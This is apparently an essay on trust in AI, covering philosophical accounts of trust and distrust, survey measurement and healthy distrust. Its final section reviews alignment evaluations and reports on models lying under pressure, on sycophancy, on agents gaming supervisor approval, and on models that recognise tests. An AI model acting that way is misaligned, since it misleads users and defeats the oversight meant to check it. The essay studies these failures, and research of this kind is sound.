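Hawley's account has an advantage when trustor and trustee barely know each other, because it requires only that a person keep her commitments, whether out of love, professional pride or fear of dismissal. But people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, and the veteran trusted them to ignore it. They followed it, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed. Hawley could answer that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to save whoever was in most danger.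 She allowed commitments to be implicit, and even unwelcome, but the more freely we assume such commitments, the less we can use the account to judge in advance when to trust.

Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness through self-interest. He thought people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and therefore treat the other person's interests as part of their own. This account fits business well. A supplier who hopes for repeat orders has a reason to care whether his parts work, and the buyer doesn't need to know anything else about his character.

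The Stanford entry tests Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats his female employees well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. He wants the relationship to continue, and he serves nearly all of their interests. He ignores only their interest in not being objectified, which he can do safely because they don't know he is objectifying them. He seems to be trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would disagree if they found out why he had hired them.

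The employer example shows a general weakness in trust based on self-interest. A trustee who wants to keep a relationship going has a reason to serve the interests that the trustor can check on, but much less reason to serve those the trustor can't. The company in the earlier melanoma example, which earned a fee on every biopsy, is in the same position. It needs the hospital to be satisfied with the software, but the hospital can be satisfied even if some of the biopsies are unnecessary.

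### Trust in objects

All these accounts assume that trust is directed at people or groups of people. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) describes a kind of trust that people can also have in objects. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it and stop asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she relies on it without thinking about whether it will hold. People trust search engines and online calendars in the same way.

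Nguyen also explains how an object could betray someone. When we stop questioning a thing, we make it almost a part of ourselves, so a phone that loses our appointments can betray us as a failing memory can. This kind of trust is useful because nobody has time to check everything they depend on. It is also dangerous, because people can make a tool part of their thinking too quickly and never notice its mistakes.

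Ferrario, Loi and Viganò take a similar view of medical AI. They say a physician first relies on a system while she gathers information about how well it performs, and begins to trust it when she is willing to rely on it without gathering more. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues doubt that an absence of monitoring is enough to separate trust from reliance. Surprisingly, it would mean that a neighbour who set her clock by Kant's daily walk, and never wondered whether he was on time, trusted him after all. Nguyen could accept this, since he treats the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others. But "trust" in this sense describes the trustor's state of mind and leaves open whether the trustee owes her anything.

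If trust means not asking questions, more of it isn't always better. Madoff's investors would have lost even more money if they had trusted him more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that we should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting only the trustworthy. In a passage quoted in *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope, 2024), she calls it "demanding" to place and refuse trust intelligently, and warns that some people "pretend to competence and expertise that they lack".

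The earlier case of the doctor who trusted a model for its polished interface showed that the reasons for trust matter as well as the results. But even a good reason can mislead. In an example from *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an untrustworthy system gives one patient advice that happens to agree with the medical guidelines. The patient has a good reason to follow that advice, but the system may be dangerous for other patients.

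### The category-error argument

Some philosophers think that neither trust nor distrust of an AI system can be well placed, because the system is the wrong kind of thing for either. Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In a newspaper article in 2019, he called the idea behind the guidelines "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, proposed giving up "trustworthy AI" and speaking of "reliable AI" instead. Zanotti and colleagues, who defend the phrase, set out the reasoning behind this kind of criticism. In slightly different words, it is:

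1. Something can be trustworthy only if it can have goodwill towards people or answer to them for what it does.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and can't answer for anything.
3. So AI systems can't be trustworthy. People can rely on them but can't properly trust them.

On this argument, it would be a category error to call an AI system either trustworthy or untrustworthy. It makes sense to ask whether a swindler is trustworthy, but asking this about an AI system would be like asking what colour the number seven is. Critics also worry that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to imagine human feelings in software, and that companies can use it to look ethical without changing anything.

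The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. How tempting that is depends on the account of trust:

| What trust adds to reliance | Did Kant's neighbours trust him? | Can people trust software? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on goodwill | No | Only if it can have goodwill |
| Readiness to feel betrayed | Only if they held him responsible for being on time | Only if people can sensibly hold it responsible |
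| Belief that the trustee has made the trustor's interests part of its own | No | Only if it has interests |
| Belief in a commitment | No, as he had made none | Only if it can have commitments |
| An end to questioning | Yes, if they had stopped checking | Yes |

### Does trust require goodwill or answerability?

The first premise is false for some ordinary uses of the word. Faulkner points out in *Testimony and Trust* that people talk of trusting that the car will start or that the ice will hold. This is predictive trust, which means relying on something and believing that things will turn out well. Such trust can be disappointed but not betrayed. Metzinger and Ryan can accept that people talk this way, because their complaint is that official documents use a word with richer associations for something that has only the predictive kind of trustworthiness.

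Pope rejects the premise more generally. Every account that proposes one essential ingredient in trust faces counterexamples, often from its rivals, and the cases above bear this out. Pope concludes that trust comes in many forms, all of which dispose people to rely on something. If so, people can trust AI, and the question is whether they should. This is a sensible way to end the argument about the word, but a critic can agree that trust has many forms and still say that an AI system can't have the kind of trustworthiness that makes betrayal possible.

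Zanotti and colleagues make a more ambitious reply, suggesting that we first ask what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is for. Of the seven requirements in the European guidelines, only technical robustness and safety covers matters such as accuracy and resistance to attack. An accurate skin cancer model may still work badly for some patients, doctors may be unable to tell how it reached a diagnosis, and it may be unclear who is responsible when the diagnosis is wrong. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that "reliable" is too narrow and that we need a word that includes ethics.

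They therefore distinguish trust in AI from trust in people. Both start from reliability, require something ethical in addition, and give a vulnerable person some assurance when she can't be certain of the outcome. If a colleague holds an old ladder while someone climbs it, the climber's extra assurance comes from the colleague's moral obligation not to let go. With AI, it comes from fairness, transparency and human oversight. Trust in AI, on this account, doesn't require goodwill, so the category-error argument doesn't apply to it. They don't extend this concept of trust to lifts and thermostats, which act less independently than AI systems and in ways that are easier to predict and understand.

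Accuracy is not all that matters in an AI system, but it is less clear that "trustworthy" is the right word for what else does. A colleague's obligation to hold a ladder is reassuring because she can recognise it and keep holding even if she is tempted to let go. An AI system's fairness, like its accuracy, is something it reliably achieves or fails to achieve. A doctor can rely on a model to label moles correctly and to work equally well on dark and light skin, without needing a concept beyond reliance. Zanotti and colleagues object that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, but the customers of the poisoned shop in Baier's example are extremely vulnerable, and they rely on the shop because they no longer trust it.

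They also warn that if we build ethics into the idea of reliability, people may treat ethics as a technical matter and stop feeling responsible. That risk is real, but the term "trustworthy AI" carries it too, because a company that describes its software as trustworthy encourages customers to judge the software rather than the company.

### Do AI systems lack what trust requires?

Few people on either side claim that today's AI systems have goodwill. Zanotti and colleagues assume that they don't, and regard machines with free will and consciousness as conjecture. But Jones wrote in 1996 that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted, while machinery can only be relied on (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her artificial agents included firms and government bodies. If a firm can have enough of a will to be trusted, we can't dismiss software just because it isn't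 human. We have to ask what a will does for the trustor and whether software could do any of the same things.

A good motive makes someone's conduct more predictable in situations nobody planned for, and it also shows that she cares about the person who depends on her. A stable aim could make conduct more predictable without showing care. Suppose a hospital uses software to book appointments and one of its clinics floods. A program that only follows a list of rules might keep booking patients into the flooded building. A program that steadily aimed to get patients seen quickly would look for rooms elsewhere, as a conscientious secretary would. The patients would have good reason to depend on the second program in an emergency, although it would not care about them, and they would have no reason to feel betrayed if it failed.

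According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Starke and colleagues would judge a medical AI system by its reliability, its competence and its "intentions", meaning the aims its developers have put into it. In their view, a doctor should ask whether those aims are compatible with hers. The weakness is that "intention" here means less than it ordinarily does, so a critic can accept everything they say about aims and still deny that it amounts to trustworthiness.

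Dogs are a useful case between software and people. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers and doctors who work with autonomous systems should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A dog's handler can't fully predict the animal but remains responsible for what it does. Wood also separates performance trust, which is trust that something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that often holds fire because its designers wanted to protect civilians may strike targets less reliably than another weapon but be more ethical. So a system's aims can matter separately from its abilities. Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. One is awkward here, because many people believe that a dog can be fond of its handler.

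Jones's later account makes the second premise harder to assess. It requires a trustee to respond to the fact that someone is counting on her, and in one sense a chatbot can do this. If a user writes that she will give her child the dose it recommends, it may add a warning or recommend calling a pharmacist. But the trustee described in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* understands that another person has made plans and weighs this in deciding what to do. Whether a language model does anything like this, or only produces the words that usually follow such a message, depends on how the model works, not on how trust is defined.

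### Trusting the people behind the system

One can also accept both premises and keep most of what people want from "trustworthy AI" by trusting developers, hospitals and regulators while relying on the software. Baier's theory allows this, since she counted firms and nations among the things people can trust. Hawley's definition seems to fit companies especially well, because they make many explicit commitments in contracts and published policies. The definition also doesn't require anyone to believe that a company is kind.

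According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), however, Hawley herself was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. If she was right, redirecting trust from software to a company only swaps one thing that can't be trusted for another. The doubt is less troubling when particular people make the commitment. If a company's chief scientist promises a hospital that she will report any drop in accuracy on dark skin, and then hides one, the doctors can reasonably feel that she has betrayed them.

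A developer's promises cover only some of what a doctor depends on when using an AI model. The developer can promise to test the model, publish the results and fix mistakes, but she can't sincerely promise that its next answer will be right. The doctor has to trust the developer to keep those promises, and has to rely on the model for the answer.

### What could count as evidence of goodwill?

Suppose two companies sell identical software for detecting melanoma, with the threshold set low so that it often recommends a biopsy. One company chose that threshold because a panel of dermatologists judged that missing a cancer was much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The other chose it because it earns a fee on every biopsy. The two products will get the same score on every test, but only the first company has shown any concern for patients. The difference may become visible if new research shows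 that the low threshold does more harm than good, since the first company would then have a reason to raise it, while the second would still have a financial reason not to.

Two systems with different aims can also have identical records, because a record covers only the situations that have come up, and different aims often call for the same behaviour. Suppose that a trustee's aims conflict with the trustor's in 1 situation out of 1,000. If an examiner picks 500 situations at random, the chance that none of them contains a conflict is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 situations. These figures assume that the trustee behaves the same way in tests as at any other time, but a trustee that knows when someone is watching can pass any number of tests.

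For this reason, good conduct is evidence of goodwill only if a trustee without goodwill would have been less likely to behave that way. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. If the choice is between goodwill and fear of punishment, then:

new odds of goodwill = old odds × (chance of the conduct given goodwill ÷ chance of the conduct given fear)

Suppose a shopkeeper finds a tin that someone may have tampered with. If a guard is watching, the shopkeeper is 99% likely to throw it away whether he cares about his customers or only fears arrest, so seeing him do this any number of times is no evidence of which motive he has. If nobody could ever find out, he might throw the tin away 90% of the time if he cares about his customers, but only 30% of the time if he only fears arrest. Someone who started with even odds and saw him throw it away should then think goodwill is three times as likely as fear.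 But customers rarely see what a shopkeeper does when he thinks nobody can see him.

Baier's paper suggests other places to look for evidence of goodwill. One is what a trustee does when the instructions don't cover the situation. She mentions a child whose parent sends him to post an important letter, and who might find the postbox sealed for security. A sensible child brings the letter home instead of leaving it on top of the box. Nobody told him to, so his choice shows that he understood the errand's purpose. Another is how trustees account for their own decisions. Baier thought that when we trust people to use their judgement, we also trust them not to mislead us about how they used it. A surgeon who volunteers that an operation went badly because of her own mistake gives her patient better evidence of goodwill than a dozen successful operations would.

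Baier also proposed judging whether a relationship of trust is morally decent by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. She imagines a husband who trusts his wife to look after their children because he is counting on her fear of poverty and of losing them. If she realised this, she would start looking for ways to protect herself from him. Love and professional pride usually survive such a discovery, and may even grow stronger. A hospital that learned about one software company's panel of dermatologists would probably be reassured, while a hospital that learned about the other company's biopsy fees would probably cancel the contract. A company's willingness to explain its reasons is therefore some evidence of goodwill, as long as outsiders can check that those are its real reasons.

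If the second premise of the category-error argument is true, all of this could be evidence only about the people who made the software, or about whether it has a stable aim that will hold up in new situations, and not about goodwill in the software itself. Suppose two trustees would act alike in every possible situation, including those nobody will ever test. If both kept all their commitments, Hawley would count them as equally trustworthy. Baier would not if only one acted out of goodwill, and the women who worked for the sexist employer would probably agree with her. If the trustees are two programs with no feelings or motives, it is hard to see what difference would remain, and a doctor choosing between them would have no reason to prefer either.

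## Appropriate distrust and monitoring

A doctor can lack trust in a diagnostic model without distrusting it. If she first heard of the model this morning, she probably has no opinion of it. A questionnaire that runs only from low trust to high trust may give her the same score as a colleague who has watched the model miss three melanomas. But the first doctor needs information about the model, while her colleague may need to stop using it.

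### Distrust and the absence of trust

Philosophers mostly agree that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that distrusting someone is more than deciding not to rely on them. In Katherine Hawley's example, a person doesn't ask a colleague for help because the colleague is very busy. The colleague has no reason to mind, but she would probably be hurt to learn that someone distrusted her for no good reason.

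Hawley explained distrust, like trust, in terms of commitment. To distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to keep it. The woman in the earlier example who brings too much lunch to work has made no commitment to feed anyone, so a colleague can doubt that there will be leftovers tomorrow without distrusting her.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz objects with the example of a financier who buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it seems wrong to say he distrusts them. On D'Cruz's own account, people who distrust someone tend to avoid relying on her because they see her as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. These are roughly the opposites of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds of trust.

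Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued in 1998 that people often trust a party in some respects and distrust it in others. Nobody can do both about the same matter at the same time. They defined distrust as confident negative expectations of someone's conduct. A lot of distrust makes a person wary and vigilant, which is different from the lack of hope and confidence that comes with little trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) applies this to someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references.

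### One scale or two?

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire that researchers now most often use to measure trust in AI, though it was written for automation in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury found an almost perfect negative correlation between the two sets of ratings (−0.95 to −0.96) and concluded that they measured one thing. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

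The average can give similar scores to people with different views of a system. Someone who knows little about it and rates every statement 2 scores 3.67 overall. Someone who has good reasons both to use it and to be wary of it, and who rates every statement 6, scores 4.33. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. In the videos of failures, the chatbot answered, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

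The researchers then compared two statistical models of the ratings. One assumed a single underlying factor behind all 12 answers, and the other assumed separate factors for trust and distrust:

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

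Two factors fit better than one on every measure, but their RMSEA is still far from the target. This is good evidence against a single factor and weaker evidence that there are exactly two. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of −1. Two other tests also supported two factors. Spain and colleagues found this for automation in 2008, and Perrig and colleagues later found it for an AI system that estimated property values.

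Another possible explanation is the wording of the five distrust statements, which are all negative. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can create a second factor unrelated to their attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. They also found that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the second figure should be about −0.41. But a tendency among some people to choose high numbers for every question could produce the same pattern, so this evidence doesn't settle whether trust and distrust are separate.

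In these videos, the AI either performed well or failed, so viewers had little reason to both trust and distrust it. A better test would use an AI system that deserved both. Until someone runs that test, researchers can report separate scores for trust and distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, without extra work or loss of information.

Online posts about AI are also hard to sort into trust and distrust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI. The model labelled 31% as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. The last figure is probably too low, because in a test the model found only 15% of the posts that human annotators had labelled "both", though even the annotators put only about 3% of posts in that category. The percentages also count posts rather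 than people, so someone who praises a chatbot's poems in one post and complains about its references in another would count once under trust and once under distrust.

### When distrust is warranted

The most obvious reason to distrust a system is that it does its job badly, and this is also the reason people give most often. Pessianzadeh and colleagues labeled about 88% of the posts that express distrust as describing unreliability, and about 16% as expressing a belief that the AI has harmful intentions.

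Distrust can also be reasonable when a system works well. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system, but a customer may still distrust it because the insurer makes more money if the estimates are too high. Paaßen and colleagues think this distrust may be justified even if the insurer overcharges no one.

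Distrust, like trust, can be justified without being well-grounded. The customer's distrust is justified because she has good evidence of a conflict of interest and can't inspect the calculation, but it is not well-grounded if the estimates are accurate and the insurer uses them fairly. An auditor who published the results of a proper check would give her a reason to change her mind.

Paaßen and colleagues describe healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. This definition suits software better than the ones psychologists wrote for distrust between people. Lewicki and colleagues, for example, included a tendency to attribute "sinister intentions" to the other party, which makes little sense for software. The insurance customer can distrust the software because of who is using it and why, without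 thinking that it wishes her harm. She might not object if a hospital used the same software to decide which patients to invite for screening.

A record of mistreatment is another good reason for distrust. Paaßen and colleagues mention face recognition systems that work less well for some skin colours, and unjustified high risk scores for Black people in the American criminal justice system. A dark-skinned patient who knows about these cases has some reason to be wary of a melanoma model before she sees any of its results. If the model is less accurate on dark skin, as in the earlier example, her caution is also well-grounded.

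Philosophers who write about oppression have defended this kind of distrust. Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on the writings of Martin Luther King Jr., defines it as a confident belief that others will not act justly. King distrusted white moderates without assuming they meant harm, since people can also fail to act justly out of fear or ignorance. Krishnamurthy values such distrust because it can move people to resist tyranny. Her definition also applies to the melanoma model, since developers may neglect dark skin without malice.

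People with good reasons to distrust a system often can't act on them. Paaßen and colleagues point out that workplace rules may require employees to follow a system's output, and people who need welfare payments may have to accept the use of one in deciding their applications. If a welfare office counted how many applicants went along with its system and called this trust, it would mostly be measuring their lack of alternatives.

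Paaßen and colleagues take this further with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A risk comes from a person's own decision, while a danger comes from outside. A doctor who decides to use a model takes a risk, but a patient who has no say in the decision faces a danger. Luhmann tied trust to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask the patient to trust the model. This seems too strong, because a patient can have an opinion about whether the model should be used on her. But the distinction is a good reason not to treat her silence as approval.

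### When distrust is misplaced

Undeserved distrust does harm. D'Cruz and others point out that it dishonours people and deprives those who distrust them of knowledge. It also tends to follow stereotypes that portray whole groups as untrustworthy. D'Cruz therefore recommends "humble trust", which includes being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches such a stereotype.

Distrust of a melanoma model can lead a patient to reject a correct diagnosis and die, even though it can't dishonour the model as it might a person. The psychologist Ruth Mayo calls a distrustful frame of mind a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more sensitive to false information but also more inclined to disbelieve true information.

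Paaßen and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own proposal. If healthy distrust includes feelings that people can't fully explain, how long should an institution wait for everyone to get over them? They reply that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance. They add that people need time to learn about a new use before they can make an informed decision.

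This is a good argument for delaying new and consequential uses, but it doesn't justify distrust that no evidence could reduce. Paaßen and colleagues offer a better test elsewhere in the paper. They argue that anyone who distrusts one thing has to trust something else, and that we should judge distrust by what it relies on. A dermatologist who distrusts a label because it conflicts with her long experience of similar moles is relying on something relevant, unlike a doctor who distrusts it because the interface is ugly.

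### Distrust and appropriate reliance

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, proposed that a healthy amount of distrust could help people avoid both overreliance and underreliance. They developed the argument with two colleagues in a survey of user studies, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023). Raising people's trust helps if they reject good advice. If they accept bad advice, lowering their trust will make them reject more of it, but also more good advice. Visser and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a system, and that distrust may help them do so.

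They support this with psychological experiments. In one series, distrust improved people's memory, apparently because it made them notice differences where trusting people noticed similarities. In one of those experiments, people in a trusting state of mind also accepted more misinformation. The findings are suggestive, but none of them is about people's reliance on AI.

The ability Visser and colleagues want may also not be a kind of distrust. A doctor whose trust has good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, could recognise when to reject a model's labels without feeling any suspicion.

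The better argument for measuring distrust separately is that trust and distrust can have different causes, as they did in a study of website design that Visser and colleagues mention. Suppose a company improves its melanoma model's accuracy from 90% to 95% but still earns a fee on every biopsy. Doctors may trust the new version more as a judge of photographs and distrust the company as much as before. Researchers who combined the two attitudes in a survey would see only a modest improvement and miss that further gains in accuracy can't remove the remaining distrust.

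Many researchers still look only for increases in trust. In the studies that Visser and colleagues surveyed, explanations raised users' trust more often than they clearly lowered it, though many results were mixed. An increase is good only if the system deserved more trust. When an explanation exposes a fault, as in the husky experiment, a fall in trust is the better result.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

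People who distrust a system often check it, which fits the view, mentioned earlier, that trust involves an absence of monitoring. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this view "trust as anti-monitoring". In the full form of trust, a doctor believes that a model is trustworthy, and because of that belief she relies on it with little or no monitoring. Belief and monitoring can also come apart, as Ferrario and Loi show with four kinds of doctor:

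| | Little monitoring | A lot of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the model is trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has used the model often and knows its typical errors | A careful doctor who finds the model useful but looks out for obvious errors |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago and has never used the model |

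On this view, explanations can't directly build trust, although developers often promote them for that purpose. An explanation of a particular label is useful to a doctor mainly because it helps her check the label. But checking is monitoring, so a doctor who uses the explanation to check shows less than full trust. She might instead stop checking because the model comes with explanations. Ferrario and Loi think this would be a mistake, because she needs test results, not explanations, to know how often the model is right.

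Ferrario and Loi shift the focus from a doctor's trust in a model to a patient's trust in the doctor and model together, a pair they call the "AI-user dyad". Patients usually depend on this pair rather than on a model alone. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about a photograph but hesitates to overrule it, because it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the model are far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. The explanation doesn't increase her trust in the model, but it gives her patient a reason to trust her and the model together. Doctors' incomplete trust in AI can therefore be part of the public's reason to trust its use.

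One objection is that a doctor who checks a model for six months and finds few mistakes may reasonably trust it more in the seventh. Ferrario and Loi reply that checks can't increase trust in interactions that have already happened. They accept that explanations can increase future trust, but only if the explanations lead developers to improve the model and independent tests confirm the improvement.

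The reply is too restrictive, because checks can provide evidence about a model without improving it. If a doctor uses explanations to examine 200 labels and finds good reasons behind nearly all of them, she has learned something about the model, even if she would have learned more from a large test. In Ferrario and Loi's own example, the trained doctor stops monitoring partly because she has learned the model's error patterns and discussed its internal logic with its engineers. So a tool for checking a model can lead to trust later, provided the checks could have revealed problems.

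In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not measurably improve people's accuracy. This is another problem for Ferrario and Loi, who suggest that because data on how well particular doctor-and-model pairs perform are hard to get, patients can treat explanations as a sign that a pair is reliable. A hospital has to test whether a particular explanation helps doctors catch errors. Ferrario and Loi accept that their argument needs this kind of research.

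Nor can researchers simply read trust off the amount of monitoring, because monitoring also depends on what is at stake. A check is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

In the earlier comparison, a "benign" label is 98% likely to be right and a guess about a folder is 70% likely to be right. If a second opinion would catch 80% of wrong labels and a missed melanoma is a loss of 1,000 units, the expected benefit of a second opinion is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 units, so it is worth getting if it takes 5 units of effort. If a filing error is a loss of only 10 units, the expected benefit of a check that catches 80% of such errors is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 units, so it is not worth 5 units of effort. Monitoring is a better sign of trust when researchers compare people doing the same task with the same stakes.

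### What a measure of appropriate distrust would need

Most of the experiments described so far let people accept or reject an answer. That is too little to measure appropriate distrust, which can call for at least three different responses. People may need to refuse to use a system, check its output, or contest the way an institution is using it. A test should include situations in which each of these is right, along with ordinary cases in which the right response is to accept:

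| Situation | Appropriate response | What a log of accepted and rejected labels would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model, built for adults, labels a child's mole | Refuse to use the label | A rejection |
| The photograph is blurred, and the doctor can take another | Check | An acceptance or a rejection, depending on the second photograph |
| The model keeps missing melanomas on dark skin | Contest its use by reporting the pattern to the hospital | Several unconnected rejections |
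| The photograph is sharp and similar to those in the model's tests | Accept | An acceptance |

The third situation is the easiest to miss. A doctor who corrects every error the model makes on dark skin, without reporting it, will have an excellent record, but the same errors will continue to harm other doctors' patients.

The ordinary cases matter because without them, a person who distrusted everything would get full marks. A simple score would subtract one proportion from another:

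selective distrust = share of doubtful cases treated with caution − share of sound cases treated with caution

Suppose 20 of 100 cases are doubtful, and a doctor's score is the percentage of doubtful cases in which she is cautious minus the percentage of sound ones. A doctor who refuses, checks or contests all 100 scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as a doctor who accepts everything. A doctor who is cautious in 16 of the 20 doubtful cases and 8 of the 80 sound ones scores 80% − 10%, or 70 percentage points. Researchers would also have to record whether she chose the right kind of caution, since taking a second photograph won't help if the patient is a child and the model was never meant for children.

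Visser and colleagues summarise four requirements that T. Miller proposed in 2022 for studying warranted trust and distrust. Researchers should measure how well people do the task, include real risk, let people choose whether to rely on the system, and vary how trustworthy the system is. Varying trustworthiness, like the test that Jacovi and colleagues suggested for warranted trust, can show why people are cautious. If doctors are just as wary after learning that researchers have fixed the model's weakness on dark skin, that weakness was probably not the reason for their distrust.

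A study of doctors would still leave out the patients and insurance customers who are never asked to accept or reject the AI's output. To include them, researchers would have to find out whether people know that an institution is using AI on their case, whether they can challenge the result without losing their treatment or insurance, and how often justified challenges succeed.

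## What alignment evaluations measure and leave unmeasured

Alignment evaluations mostly examine the model, not the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. Developers and outside researchers give a model questions, tasks or invented situations and judge how it behaves. How much anyone can learn about trust this way depends on what the researchers observe.

### Consistency

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the drop may be larger than it would be on everyday questions.

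Two models with the same single-try score can be unreliable in different ways. Suppose each is right 97% of the time, but one always fails on the same 3 questions in 100, while the other has a random 3% chance of failing on every question. If each model has five tries at every question and must be right every time, the first scores 97% and the second scores 0.97⁵, or about 86%. If the models were classifying moles, a doctor could learn which ones the first model gets wrong and examine those herself. The second model's errors have no such pattern, though she could catch most of them by asking twice.

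Some examples in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) show how misleading one try can be. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and then seven rewordings of each question with the same meaning. The measure of inconsistency is:

inconsistency = pairs of rewordings without matching answers ÷ all pairs of rewordings

On one hard question, the model correctly chose E. On seven rewordings of that question, it chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Of the 21 pairs of answers to the rewordings, 4 match, so its inconsistency is 17 ÷ 21, or about 0.81. On an easy question, it answered the original wording incorrectly and all seven rewordings correctly, for an inconsistency of 0. An ordinary benchmark would have marked the hard question correct and the easy one wrong.

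Consistency tests provide evidence about a part of competence that average accuracy leaves out. They don't reveal motives, because a person can be consistently selfish, as Mayer and colleagues noted.

### Lies, mistakes and flattery

A false answer can come from ignorance or dishonesty, and an ordinary test of truthfulness can't distinguish the two. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to separate them. They first ask a model a question in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to change its answer. They count an answer that contradicts this belief as a lie, and a false belief as an error.

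Suppose a clinic's chatbot says, when asked neutrally, that the clinic's melanoma software is less accurate on dark skin. If the clinic then instructs it to protect sales, and it tells a customer that the software works equally well on everyone, it has lied. If it had also said this when asked neutrally, it would only have been wrong. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. Those models are now old, but the result is still a good reason to score honesty separately from accuracy, because a combined score would have shown the larger models improving.

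The method works only if the neutral answer reasonably reflects what the model believes, which is doubtful when the model's answers change with the phrasing of the question.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is harder to classify as lying because flattering answers are often opinions. Researchers can test for it by comparing a model's replies with people's, though people are an imperfect standard because they can be too harsh. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more.

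Flattery can raise users' trust in a model while making that trust less deserved. A developer who measured trust by asking users would therefore have a reason to make the model more sycophantic, whereas using a sycophancy test would give them a reason to make it less so.

Lumbroso treats sycophancy as a case of a wider problem with agents. If an agent succeeds whenever its supervisor approves, it will check its work against what it predicts the supervisor will accept rather than against the task. In a chain of agents that supervise one another, each layer adds errors of this kind, and a person at the top who sees only approvals cannot notice them.

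### Audits and models that recognise a test

Honesty tests measure what a model states, but to learn about its aims, researchers have to see what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often include behavioural audits that test this. In a typical audit at Anthropic, one model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model searches the transcript for deception, sabotage or help with harmful requests.

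The blogger nostalgebraist read the system card for Claude 4 Opus and kept wondering, if the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" The blogger strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from the card.

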